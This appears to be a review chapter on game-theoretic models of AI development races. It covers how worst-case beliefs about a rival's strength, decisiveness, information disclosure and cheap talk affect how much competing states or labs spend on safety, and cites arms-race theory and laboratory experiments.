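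Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule ranks actions by the lowest expected value that the evidence allows. As before, we leave out the case of an equal rival, so the rival is behind unless one of the two catastrophic states is true. The decision-maker sets a cap on the probability of each catastrophe.

| Cap on a stronger rival | Cap on disaster from haste | Race | Hedge | Slow | Best action |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
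| 0.80 | 0 | 34 | 31 | 22 | Race |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 18 | 18 | 16 | Race or Hedge |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 6 | 16 | 16 | Hedge or Slow |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 36 | 52 | 67 | Slow |
| 0 | 0.80 | 10 | 27 | 66 | Slow |

With a cap of 0.80 on a stronger rival, Race is the only best choice as long as the cap on disaster is below 0.40. On these payoffs, supporters of Race have to be more than twice as pessimistic about the rival as about their own safety work. If the two caps are equal, Race is never best, because Slow is best up to 0.80 and Hedge is best above that. Equal caps also weaken the case for Slow, which is far ahead when the decider rules out a stronger rival (the bottom row) but only ties with Hedge when both caps are 0.80.

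In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reach a compatible position without choosing one catastrophe as the worst case. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster however AGI develops and to keep its options open, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace.

Someone equally pessimistic about two dangers can still put a lower cap on the risk of one if evidence justifies it. Before testing an atomic bomb, for example, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere. To justify a low cap on the risk of disaster, a laboratory needs evidence that its systems stay under control even without signs that they are being tested. Someone who wants to slow down needs evidence that the rival lacks the means to get ahead.

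## How beliefs about a rival's strength change spending on safety

The payoff table has three fixed combinations of speed and safety. In race models, each side can choose any level of safety, so the models show how much a belief about the rival changes that choice. Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model's best-known result is that a race can become more dangerous when the competitors learn more about one another.

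### Capability minus safety

In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins and uses its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e measures how bad a rival's safe success is for the team, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

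Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, cutting safety helps a team less, because the gap between teams is often too wide to close that way. The running example has two teams, an enmity of 1 and a spread (µ) of 2. With that spread, a team that drops all its precautions can make up half of the largest possible gap.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium and suggest that real teams could gradually reach it by cutting safety a little, seeing a rival do the same, and cutting again.

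### How a known lead sets the leader's safety

Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must keep its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking therefore gives it an expected payoff of at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The laggard stays behind if:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

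A leader that is sure to win wants as much safety as it can get, since a disaster would ruin it too. It therefore goes right up to that limit:

leader's safety = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e

With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If enmity were 0.5, it would choose 0.8 and the chance would fall to 20 per cent. If it had no lead, it would take no precautions.

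In the running example, the risk of disaster averages 42 per cent across all possible leads. A quarter of races have a lead of at least 1 and carry no risk. Four-fifths of the disasters happen in races where the lead is below 0.5. Roussel and colleagues, whose model lets states only race or pause, likewise find that the temptation to race is greatest when two states are almost level.

### What happens when teams know less

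If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weaker teams take more risks. A weak team wins only if its rival is weaker still, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x / (1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. In the running example, this level is half the team's capability. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33 per cent.

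If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε / µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But the team already has a one-in-two chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ / (2e). In the running example that equals 1, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk is 0.

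The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to other values.

| Teams | Enmity | Capability spread | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

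Complete ignorance is always the safest case, so Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing". In 2013 they thought developers were close to that state, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the last two columns are the more relevant comparison. Learning about the rival usually increases the danger, but when enmity is low and the spread is narrow, the danger falls from 78 to 67 per cent.

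Those columns differ because the conditions that make a race dangerous differ. When capabilities are secret, a disaster requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak, whereas when capabilities are public, the teams only need to be close in capability. Both situations become rarer as the spread in capability grows, but the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close.

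Enmity also depends on how bad a team thinks defeat would be compared with disaster. A team that thinks disaster is ten times as bad as defeat has an enmity of 0.1. At that level, with two teams, a spread of 2 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster is only 5 per cent.

A team may also have to guess how many rivals it has. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, believing in a third, hidden competitor lowers the safest choice in the running example from 1 to 2/3. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

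### A leader that overestimates its rival

In all these cases, the teams' beliefs are incomplete but not wrong. A worst-case assumption can make a team's beliefs wrong, because it fills in what the team doesn't know with a frightening possibility. The following calculation, which is illustrative and not part of the original model, returns to the case in which the leader chooses its level of safety based on the size of its lead, but now the leader assumes its lead is smaller than it is.

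| Share of its true lead that the leader believes in | Risk of disaster |
|---:|---:|
| All | 42% |
| Three-quarters | 52% |
| Half | 67% |
| One-quarter | 83% |
| None (it assumes a tie) | 100% |

A leader that believes its lead is half its true size sets its safety at half the true lead. It is then completely safe only with the largest possible lead of 2, when a lead of 1 would have been enough, and the average risk of disaster is two-thirds. If it assumes a tie, it takes no precautions and disaster is certain. The leader would have won all of these races at the safety level its true lead allowed, so the extra speed gains it nothing. It makes the same mistake as a decider in the payoff table who races against a weak rival and scores 50 instead of 90.

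Fear of disaster reduces the effect of underestimating the lead but does not eliminate it. With an enmity of 0.1, seeing only half the lead raises the risk of disaster from 5 to 10 per cent. Assuming an exact tie still makes disaster certain, because even the smallest advantage decides the race in this model.

Underestimating the rival is dangerous too. If the leader in the running example thinks its lead is twice its true size, it takes too many precautions and loses whenever the true lead is below 1, which happens in three-quarters of races. A laggard with an enmity of 1 takes no precautions in equilibrium, and if it still takes none here, the overall risk is 75 per cent. If the laggard notices the leader's mistake and cuts only as much safety as it needs to win, the risk is about 56 per cent. The model therefore supports accurate estimates of a rival more than optimistic ones.

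A leader that doesn't know its lead can also apply one of the decision rules. Suppose it knows only that it is ahead by at least 0.1 and that the laggard has dropped all precautions. With an enmity of 1, the leader's payoff equals its safety level, s, if s is no greater than its lead, and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Safety level chosen | Average chance that the leader's AI wins and works |
|---|---:|---:|
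| Maximin | 0.10 | 10% |
| Robust satisficing, with a minimum of 0.40 | 0.40 | 28% |
| Minimax regret | 0.50 | 31% |
| Expected value | 0.67 | 33% |

Under maximin, the leader sets safety at 0.10, the smallest lead it might have. It then never loses, but causes a disaster nine times out of ten. Under minimax regret, it chooses 0.50. At a higher level, it could lose a race it would have won with almost as much safety, and at a lower level, it could end up more than 0.50 short of complete safety. Maximizing expected value does slightly better than minimax regret because it uses the model's probabilities for the different leads, which minimax regret does not need.

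### A laggard that gives up

Pessimism can have the opposite effect on a laggard. In the public case with an enmity of 1, a laggard behind by 1 or more cannot gain by cutting safety, so the leader can be completely safe. Suppose the true gap is only 0.3, but the laggard believes it is at least 1 and stops competing. If the leader sees this, it can raise its safety from 0.3 to 1, which cuts the risk from 70 per cent to zero. Otherwise, it still takes the precautions suited to a lead of 0.3, and the risk stays at 70 per cent.

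So overestimating a rival's strength can end a race if the lagging program does it, but make the race much worse if the leading program does. A program that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell which effect its own pessimism will have.

Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir's *Designing Dynamic Contests* shows that in innovation contests, news of a competitor's progress can discourage those who are behind and reduce their effort. But they may take dangerous risks before they quit. In Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower can make steady progress or take a risky step that might bring it level with the leader. It gambles to catch up, however poor the average return, until the leader is so far ahead that it drops out. Liu's model doesn't include a disaster that harms everyone, so it shows why a follower would take such risks but not how much harm they would do to others.

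### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the Armstrong model, the slightest advantage in score wins for certain. Real research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore make the result a matter of probability:

chance that i wins = exp(m kᵢ) / [exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)]

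As before, k is a state's performance, which is its capability minus its safety. The new term, m, is decisiveness, which measures how likely a small lead in performance is to win the race. If m is 0, each state is equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the Armstrong model.

Decisiveness, m, strongly affects what a state does when it believes a race is tied. In a tie, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning at a rate of m / 4. If both states know they are tied, the gain from cutting safety balances the added danger at a safety level of 2 / (m e), capped at 1, where e is enmity. The table gives illustrative values for an enmity of 1.

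| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety level in a tied race |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 55% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

Assuming that a rival is level is disastrous in a highly decisive race but harmless if m, which measures decisiveness, is 2 or less. Officials who argue for cutting safety because a rival is level with them therefore also have to believe that a slightly faster program would win.

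Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. Telling two states how strong they both are can calm them if they are far apart or alarm them if they are close. In a very decisive race, the alarm has the larger effect. As decisiveness falls, recklessness in a close race is no longer worthwhile, and both states quickly become more careful. Safety improves more slowly with falling decisiveness when capabilities are secret. A state that doesn't know its rival's strength bases its safety spending on its own strength, so a weak state still cuts corners in the hope of beating a rival that may be far ahead.

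With a capability spread of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities are safer than private ones when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. Public capabilities are more dangerous only if the spread of capability is also wide. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge. With the same spread and enmity, the Armstrong formulas, which correspond to unlimited decisiveness, give a risk of about 49 per cent whether capabilities are public or private.

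Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low while researchers are still searching for a method that works and high when a technology improves on an existing one. In 2023 they warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could make states reckless, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That forecast now looks much too long. If AI progress has become fast and fairly predictable, a small advantage may count for more now, which would weaken the case for publishing how strong each program is. But decisiveness also depends on whether the second-place program can still catch up, and predictable progress might make that easier.

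Safety spending depends on beliefs about decisiveness as well as on decisiveness itself. A government that thinks the race is slow and uncertain may still cut spending on safety if it believes its rival thinks otherwise, because it expects the rival to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this case for future work.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Both models so far assume that only the winner's AI can do harm. But AI developers train and test many powerful systems on the way to a goal, and the losing program could cause a disaster before the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's weight, γ, runs from 1 (only the winner matters) down to 0.5 (both matter equally).

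Each state's precautions then partly protect the other. A careful state bears all the lost speed from its precautions, but they remove only part of the danger it faces, so it takes fewer. The safest case in the Armstrong model is the one where nobody knows any capability. In the running example, the formula for that case gives a safety level equal to γ. The risk of disaster therefore rises from 0 when only the winner's safety matters to 25 per cent when γ is 0.75, and to 50 per cent when both states' safety matters equally.

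The loser also tends to be the weaker and more reckless state, which adds to the danger when capabilities are private. Risk also rises with the loser's weight in simulations where capabilities are public. If the race is also very decisive, even low enmity can bring the danger close to its maximum.

A state may be pessimistic about a rival's carefulness as well as its strength. In another version of the model, states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and even a state that minds it a great deal chooses less safety against a careless rival than against a careful one. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies are the careful states and autocracies the careless ones, but this is an analogy with how each kind of state treats casualties in war, and the model would work the same way with the labels reversed. If each state assumes that the other is careless, both will cut safety even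 if both are wrong.

### When a laggard gambles

Knowledge grows during a real race, so a state that waits can learn to use a technology more safely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state would deploy a risky technology without waiting. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, the laggard deploys early and accepts the danger.

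A simple calculation, which leaves out most of their model, shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the leader will certainly win, safely, if the laggard waits. If the laggard deploys now, it wins with probability p, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses anyway. On a scale where losing costs e and a disaster costs 1, deploying is better if:

e > d / (p + d)

When the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, a laggard with a 30 per cent chance of winning will gamble if enmity is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is just 1 per cent, it will gamble only when enmity is above about 0.91. A chance of catching up later would make waiting more attractive in both cases.

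Catching up can therefore make a race safer, whereas in the Armstrong model a close race is the most dangerous kind. A capable, hostile laggard that catches up understands the technology better, so it can compete while taking less risk. If the laggard is less hostile or much weaker, the danger rises as the gap closes, as in the Armstrong model. Whether a narrow gap is good news therefore depends on the rival's hostility as well as its strength.

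In the same model, making the riskiest technology somewhat safer can increase the danger by tempting competitors who had been holding back to use it. In the simple calculation, a laggard with an enmity of 0.3 and a 30 per cent chance of winning will not deploy a technology with a 15 per cent chance of disaster, but will deploy one with a 12 per cent chance. The modest safety improvement therefore raises the risk from 0 to 12 per cent. Further improvements would lower the risk again, so this result matters for deciding when to share partial advances with a rival, but gives little reason to do less safety work.

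*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave when they fall behind. In the experiment, 338 participants played two-player races. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

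The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that cautious people would choose safety more often, but neither prediction held. When they looked for other patterns, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's last move was robust. The effect of position was weaker, depended on the player's own previous move, and in one version of the analysis was not statistically significant when both players had just chosen safety. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is better evidence of the fear of falling behind than of willingness to endanger everyone.

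### Repeated moves, learning and bluffing

In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, each competitor chooses its level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that competitors in such a static race cannot watch each other and coordinate over time. A leader that overestimates its rival cannot discover the mistake partway through and restore its precautions, and a rival cannot reward restraint. Being able to do either would probably reduce the damage from a worst-case assumption, provided the evidence arrived before anyone deployed a dangerous system. However, repeated choices don't help competitors respond to what they cannot see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms' internal capabilities are hidden for a time.

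The model by Stafford and colleagues includes repeated moves and growing knowledge, but both states can see how advanced the other is. The laggard gambles because it really is behind. A state that wrongly thought it was behind would have the same reason to gamble, and might learn of its mistake only after deploying.

Competitors in the three models cannot choose what others believe about them. In practice, developers publish some results, hide others and sometimes boast. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several reasons to reveal progress, including to signal strength and to persuade cautious competitors to leave the race. A leader that exaggerates its progress can benefit if the laggard believes it and gives up. But if the laggard concludes that it is only slightly behind, it may take the desperate risks that Liu and Stafford and colleagues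 describe. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States did this when Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production in the 1950s.

In the running example, a laggard that exaggerates its strength is even more dangerous. If it convinces the leader that the gap is half its true size, the risk of disaster rises from 42 to 67 per cent, and the laggard still loses. It might bluff anyway to attract investors, win a larger budget or gain leverage in negotiations, none of which the models include. A leader that believes every claim about a rival's strength gives that rival some control over how much safety work the leader does.

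## Whether rivals answer preparation with preparation and restraint with restraint

In the payoff table, the rival's strength stays the same whatever the decider does. A real government that sees a competitor start a crash program may start its own or conclude that it cannot keep up. If the competitor slows down, the government may relax, or it may hurry to take the lead. Two long-standing views of arms races differ on which reactions to expect.

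### The spiral view and the deterrence view

Robert Jervis set out both views in the 1970s. In the spiral view, most states mainly want to be safe, and arms races grow out of the security dilemma. When a state arms and its neighbour does the same, the state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and tend to assume the other side also knows this, so they see no innocent reason for its weapons. Jervis thought states ended up poorer and no safer partly because their leaders did not understand this process. In this view, the natural remedy is to reassure the other side.

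In the deterrence view, wars start because an aggressor expects to win easily. Strong forces and a reputation for using them prevent this, while concessions invite further demands. Deterrence theorists may even argue that an arms race can keep the peace by making war too damaging for anyone to start. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) recounts that during the Cold War the spiral view led some people to recommend friendliness towards the Soviet Union, while the deterrence view led others to recommend toughness. McNamara drew on both views, since he insisted on a large retaliatory force but expected Moscow to answer a heavy missile defence with more missiles.

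The two camps disagree largely about what the rival is like. Firmness makes a frightened rival more dangerous, while reassurance makes an ambitious one more dangerous. Decision-makers who cannot see into a rival's AI program may not know which kind they face.

The payoff table can show how much the rival's reaction matters. Suppose that a rival that speeds up because the decider races is as dangerous as one a column to the right, and that a rival that slows down because the decider does is only as dangerous as one a column to the left. Assume also that Hedge provokes no reaction. The three illustrative scores in each cell are for a rival that starts behind, level and ahead.

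| How the rival reacts | Race | Hedge | Slow | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 50, 45, 30 | 75, 55, 20 | 90, 35, 5 | Race | Hedge |
| Matches speed and restraint | 45, 30, 30 | 75, 55, 20 | 90, 90, 35 | Slow | Slow |
| Matches speed but ignores restraint | 45, 30, 30 | 75, 55, 20 | 90, 35, 5 | Race | Hedge |
| Backs down from speed, exploits restraint | 50, 50, 45 | 75, 55, 20 | 35, 5, 5 | Race | Race or Hedge |

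If the rival matches both speed and restraint, Slow is the best action in every column, so even maximin picks it. Slow becomes the worst action in every column if the rival exploits restraint. In the third row, the rival answers racing with racing, which makes Race less attractive, but not by enough to change either rule's choice. Someone arguing for restraint therefore needs evidence that the rival will answer restraint with restraint, not just that it will answer racing with racing.

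### How fear spreads

Jervis blamed spirals partly on misunderstanding. Baliga and Sjöström show that they can also trap leaders who reason perfectly and would both prefer peace.

In their model, two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Building has a cost, c, which differs between states and which only the state itself knows. A state that builds alone makes a gain, and a state that fails to build when the other does suffers a loss. If p is the chance that the other state builds, building is worthwhile when:

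c ≤ (1 − p) × gain from arming alone + p × loss from being caught unarmed

A state whose cost is below the gain is a committed armer, meaning it will build whatever it expects the other to do. Every other state would prefer that neither side built.

Suppose, for illustration, that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the gain is 0.05. The condition then becomes c ≤ 0.05 + bp. Here b is the loss minus the gain, and it measures how much an armed opponent adds to a state's reasons to arm.

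When b is 0.96, committed armers make up 5 per cent of states. Every state can work this out, so building is worthwhile for any state with a cost up to 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 0.098. Nearly 10 per cent of states therefore build. States can work that out too, so those with costs up to 0.144 also build. After ten rounds of this reasoning, 42 per cent build, and after 40 rounds, everyone does. A full arms race is the only equilibrium, even though 95 per cent of states wanted mutual restraint and none has received alarming news.

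With b at 0.5, the same reasoning raises the share that builds from 5 per cent to 7.5, then 8.75, but never above 10. A worst-case assumption changes that result, because a state that assumes the other will arm sets p at 1.

| b | Share that arms in equilibrium | Share that arms if each side assumes the other will |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 10% | 55% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 85% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.96 | 100% | 100% |

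The worst-case assumption is accurate in the bottom row and adds nothing there. It does the most damage in the rows above, where fear alone would not have caused a general race.

One side's pessimism is enough to change the other's behaviour. Suppose b is 0.5 and only one state assumes the worst, but its rival knows this. The first state arms 55 per cent of the time, so the rival arms 32.5 per cent of the time instead of 10. The first state's assumption is still wrong, but it is closer to the truth than before, and officials who check it against the rival's conduct may feel vindicated.

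If both sides assume the worst once and then base each later decision on how often the other kind of state actually armed, the share falls from 55 per cent to 32.5, then 21, and eventually back to 10. That recovery requires both sides to be able to disarm, which is harder with AI than with missiles. A government can cancel a missile order, but it cannot easily undo its engineers' knowledge of how to train a more capable model.

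Baliga and Sjöström assume that the loss from being caught unarmed is larger than any state's cost of arming, so only the bottom row of the table fits their model. If costs are evenly distributed, fear then spreads until every state arms, but it can stop spreading if states with low costs are rare enough. Formally, every state arms if, for every cost c, the share of states with costs up to c, multiplied by the loss, is at least c. When few states have low costs, a hesitant state has little reason to expect an armed opponent, so it holds back.

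Fear also need not spread if just one side's motives are public. Suppose b is 0.96 and both states learn that the first state's cost is above 0.098. The cost would be that high about nine times in ten. The first state can then hold back, since it faces only the 5 per cent chance that the other is a committed armer. The second state knows this and can hold back too, unless it is a committed armer itself. Both states arming is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. A government that could prove its reasons for building AI might therefore calm a race even if its rival stayed secretive.

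### When pessimism restrains

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, when one side arms, arming becomes more attractive to the other, so pessimism about a rival encourages arming. In other contests, the more one side does, the less the other wants to do. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2008) show in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction* that pessimism then has the opposite effect, so a side that expects its rival to do more does less itself.

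Their players form a forecast of what the other will do but do not fully trust it. Each judges an action by:

(1 − u) × expected payoff + u × [q × best payoff + (1 − q) × worst payoff]

Here u is how much the player distrusts its forecast, and q is how optimistic the player is. If u is 1 and q is 0, the player applies maximin to the other side's possible actions. If q stays at 0, a smaller u makes the player less pessimistic.

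In one of their games, two parties to a conflict choose how much effort to put into ending it. Full effort by both brings peace, worth 1 to each, while partial success brings much less. Suppose that making full effort reduces a party's payoff by 0.5, and that if only one party makes it, each gains just 0.1 from the result. It is then an equilibrium for both to make full effort, which leaves each with 0.5, and also for neither to make any, which leaves each with 0. Suppose also that each party expects full effort from the other but puts a weight u on the worst case, in which the other does nothing. Full effort is worth 0.4 more than no effort if the other party also makes full effort, and 0.4 less if the other does nothing. Once u passes 0.5, neither party makes any effort, even though each still thinks the other will most likely cooperate.

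The same logic applies to arming, even though the peace game rewards effort and arming harms the other side. Eichberger and colleagues note that when each side's effort harms the other and gives it more reason to make an effort, optimism tends to reduce effort on both sides, while pessimism tends to increase it. An arms race of the spiral kind fits this description.

Their example of the opposite case is two firms that choose how much to produce. When one firm sells more, the price falls and the other gains less by producing. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 0.25 to make. Firms that trust their forecasts produce 0.25 each. If each gives half the weight to the fear that its rival will flood the market and drive the price to zero, each produces only 0.17. Pessimism makes both firms produce less, and in this case their profits rise.

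Restraint is much less attractive if only one firm is pessimistic, because that firm then produces 0.08 while its confident rival expands to 0.33. Eichberger and colleagues have no general result for contests of this kind, because the outcome depends on which side's behaviour shifts more. They also find that an owner facing such a rival can profit by hiring an optimistic manager, because the manager's commitment to a large output makes the rival cut back. This is close to the deterrence view, in which visible determination works because the opponent backs down.

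Pessimism can also keep a newcomer out of a contest. In another of their examples, a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that one company dominates. The firm expects that company to tolerate its entry, which would earn the firm a profit of 1, but a price war would cost the firm 2. It stays out if it gives the price war a weight of a third or more. Similarly, a government that feared a ruinous race might never start a frontier AI program.

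The effect of a worst-case assumption depends on whether extra effort by one side makes extra effort by the other more or less worthwhile. Two AI programs that are almost level probably push each other to work harder, while one that is far behind may give up, as in some of the race models. The same government could react either way at different times, and a rival that cannot see the size of the gap between them will have trouble predicting which.

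### Whether talk helps

A state that fears a rival can announce that it means no harm, but a state that plans to arm has every reason to say the same, because it wants its rival to hold back. If all states send the same message, nobody learns anything from it. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and not binding.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way for cheap talk to work all the same. Each state sends either a friendly message, "Dove", or a hostile one, "Hawk", before deciding whether to arm. The states fall into three groups according to their cost of arming:

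- Very tough states have the lowest costs. They send "Dove" and arm anyway.
- Fairly tough states have slightly higher costs. They send "Hawk".
- Normal states have the highest costs. They send "Dove", and hold back unless they receive "Hawk".

Both states arm if one sends "Dove" and the other "Hawk", but neither arms if both send "Hawk". Two "Hawk" messages show that both states are fairly tough, and fairly tough states are content to hold back when they are sure that the other will. They care most about avoiding a mismatch in which only one state arms, and sending "Hawk" removes all doubt about what the other will do. Very tough states would rather send "Dove" and pass as peaceful. Normal states also send "Dove", accepting a small risk of meeting a very tough state in exchange for a good chance of peace.

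In the illustration with b at 0.96, about 40 per cent of states are very tough, 7 per cent fairly tough and 53 per cent normal. The messages cut the share that arms from 100 per cent to about 50. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this share approaches zero as committed armers become rarer, but it falls slowly. If only one state in a thousand were a committed armer and the loss from being caught unarmed stayed the same, about 22 per cent would still arm, though almost all of them would have preferred mutual restraint.

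Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. The two states in their model are unsure about the technology, not about each other's motives. Each does better by arming if the technology favours attack, whatever the other does, but prefers to cooperate if it favours defence and the other cooperates too. Both face the same technology, but each separately estimates how far it favours attack or defence, with a small error.

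Suppose two states each estimate how far a technology favours defence over attack, and each will cooperate only if it sees at least a 60 per cent chance that the other will. A state whose estimate clearly favours attack will arm. A state with the lowest estimate at which any state would cooperate thinks the other's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. If the other's is lower, the other will arm, so the chance of cooperation is at most about 50 per cent, and the state arms after all. The same argument rules out cooperation at the next-lowest estimate and at every one above it. Both states therefore arm even when the technology plainly favours defence, both know that it does, and each knows that the other knows.

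The argument fails if states are willing to cooperate when they see less than a 50 per cent chance that the other side will. In one example, a state needs only a one-in-three chance, and cooperation survives whenever both states' estimates favour defence clearly enough. A state needs less assurance when cooperating alone would harm it less, so the ability to restart a paused program quickly could encourage restraint more than better estimates would.

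Talk does not restore cooperation in the versions that Acharya and Ramsay study. They prove that it has no effect if only one state can speak, however many messages it can choose from. They also prove that it has no effect if both can speak but each has only two possible messages, provided that each state needs more than about an 88 per cent chance that the other will cooperate before it will cooperate itself. They do not know whether richer conversations would help.

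The two papers disagree about talk because they assume states are uncertain about different things. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state's own cost determines how much it fears a mismatch, so different states have reasons to send different messages. In Acharya and Ramsay's, a state with a worrying estimate has as much reason as any other to encourage its rival to cooperate, so it sends whatever message works best. Acharya and Ramsay compare their model to the period before the First World War, when the main doubt was whether attackers had the advantage, and contrast it with the period before the Second, when the doubt was about Germany's aims.

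Governments building AI face both kinds of doubt, since they do not know how badly a rival wants to win or whether a small lead in AI will prove decisive. Talks between leaders seem better suited to the first. For the second, the models give more support to costly signals, which Acharya and Ramsay suspect would often succeed where talk fails. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would be one such signal.

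### Two laboratory experiments

*Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (Khan, 2017) reports an experiment in which 160 volunteers at the University of Birmingham played a version of Baliga and Sjöström's game for money. They were split into four groups of 40, and each played once with an anonymous partner. The computer assigned the aggressive type to 10 per cent of the players, fairly aggressive to 40 per cent and normal to 50 per cent. Players knew these shares and their own type, but not their partner's. The instructions called the two choices X and Y and did not mention weapons.

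If neither player built, each got 14 points, worth £7. A player who held back while the other built got 3 points. An aggressive player always earned more by building, and got 16 points instead of 14 if the other held back. A normal player who built while the other held back got 10 or 11 points.

Two groups had costs that, according to the theory, should make fear spread to everyone. The other two had slightly higher costs for normal players, which also allowed an equilibrium in which those players held back. In one group of each kind, partners could exchange on-screen messages for three minutes before choosing.

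| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fear need not spread | 22 of 40 built | 3 of 40 built |
| Fear should spread to everyone | 26 of 40 built | 3 of 40 built |

Messages cut building from more than half of the players to fewer than one in ten, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Fear did not spread as the theory predicted. Everyone in the bottom-left group should have built, but only 26 of the 40 did, and the difference between 22 and 26 was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). Khan suggests that people do not follow the long chain of reasoning that the theory requires. The design also made the test delicate, because a normal player in that group who expected all the aggressive and fairly aggressive players to build, and no one else, would have been exactly indifferent between the two choices.

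Players who thought their partner would build were significantly more likely to build themselves, even after Khan controlled for their type and for whether they could talk.

The success of the messages is encouraging, but states may not respond to them as people did. Each group included four aggressive players, who earned more by building no matter what. In each group with messages, only three players built, so at least one aggressive player gave up money to hold back. Three minutes of friendly conversation may have created a sense of obligation that foreign ministry officials would not feel. The players also wrote whatever they liked, so the experiment does not show that talk works in the way Baliga and Sjöström describe.

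In a second set of experiments, also with 160 participants, Khan tested whether an outsider can provoke a conflict. In theory, a hawkish third party, such as a lobbyist or a partisan newspaper, knows one side's type and sends a public warning that frightens the other side into aggression, and the first side responds in kind. In the experiment, a computer took the third party's place and sent recommendations to the players. More people chose the aggressive option in some of the sessions with a recommendation, but the effect was not statistically significant. Khan thinks players may have ignored the messages or settled on the option that paid both sides equally.

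### Racing, pacing and hidden progress

In September 2026, shortly after the public calls for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh built a model of two AI firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They think its results might also apply to the United States and China.

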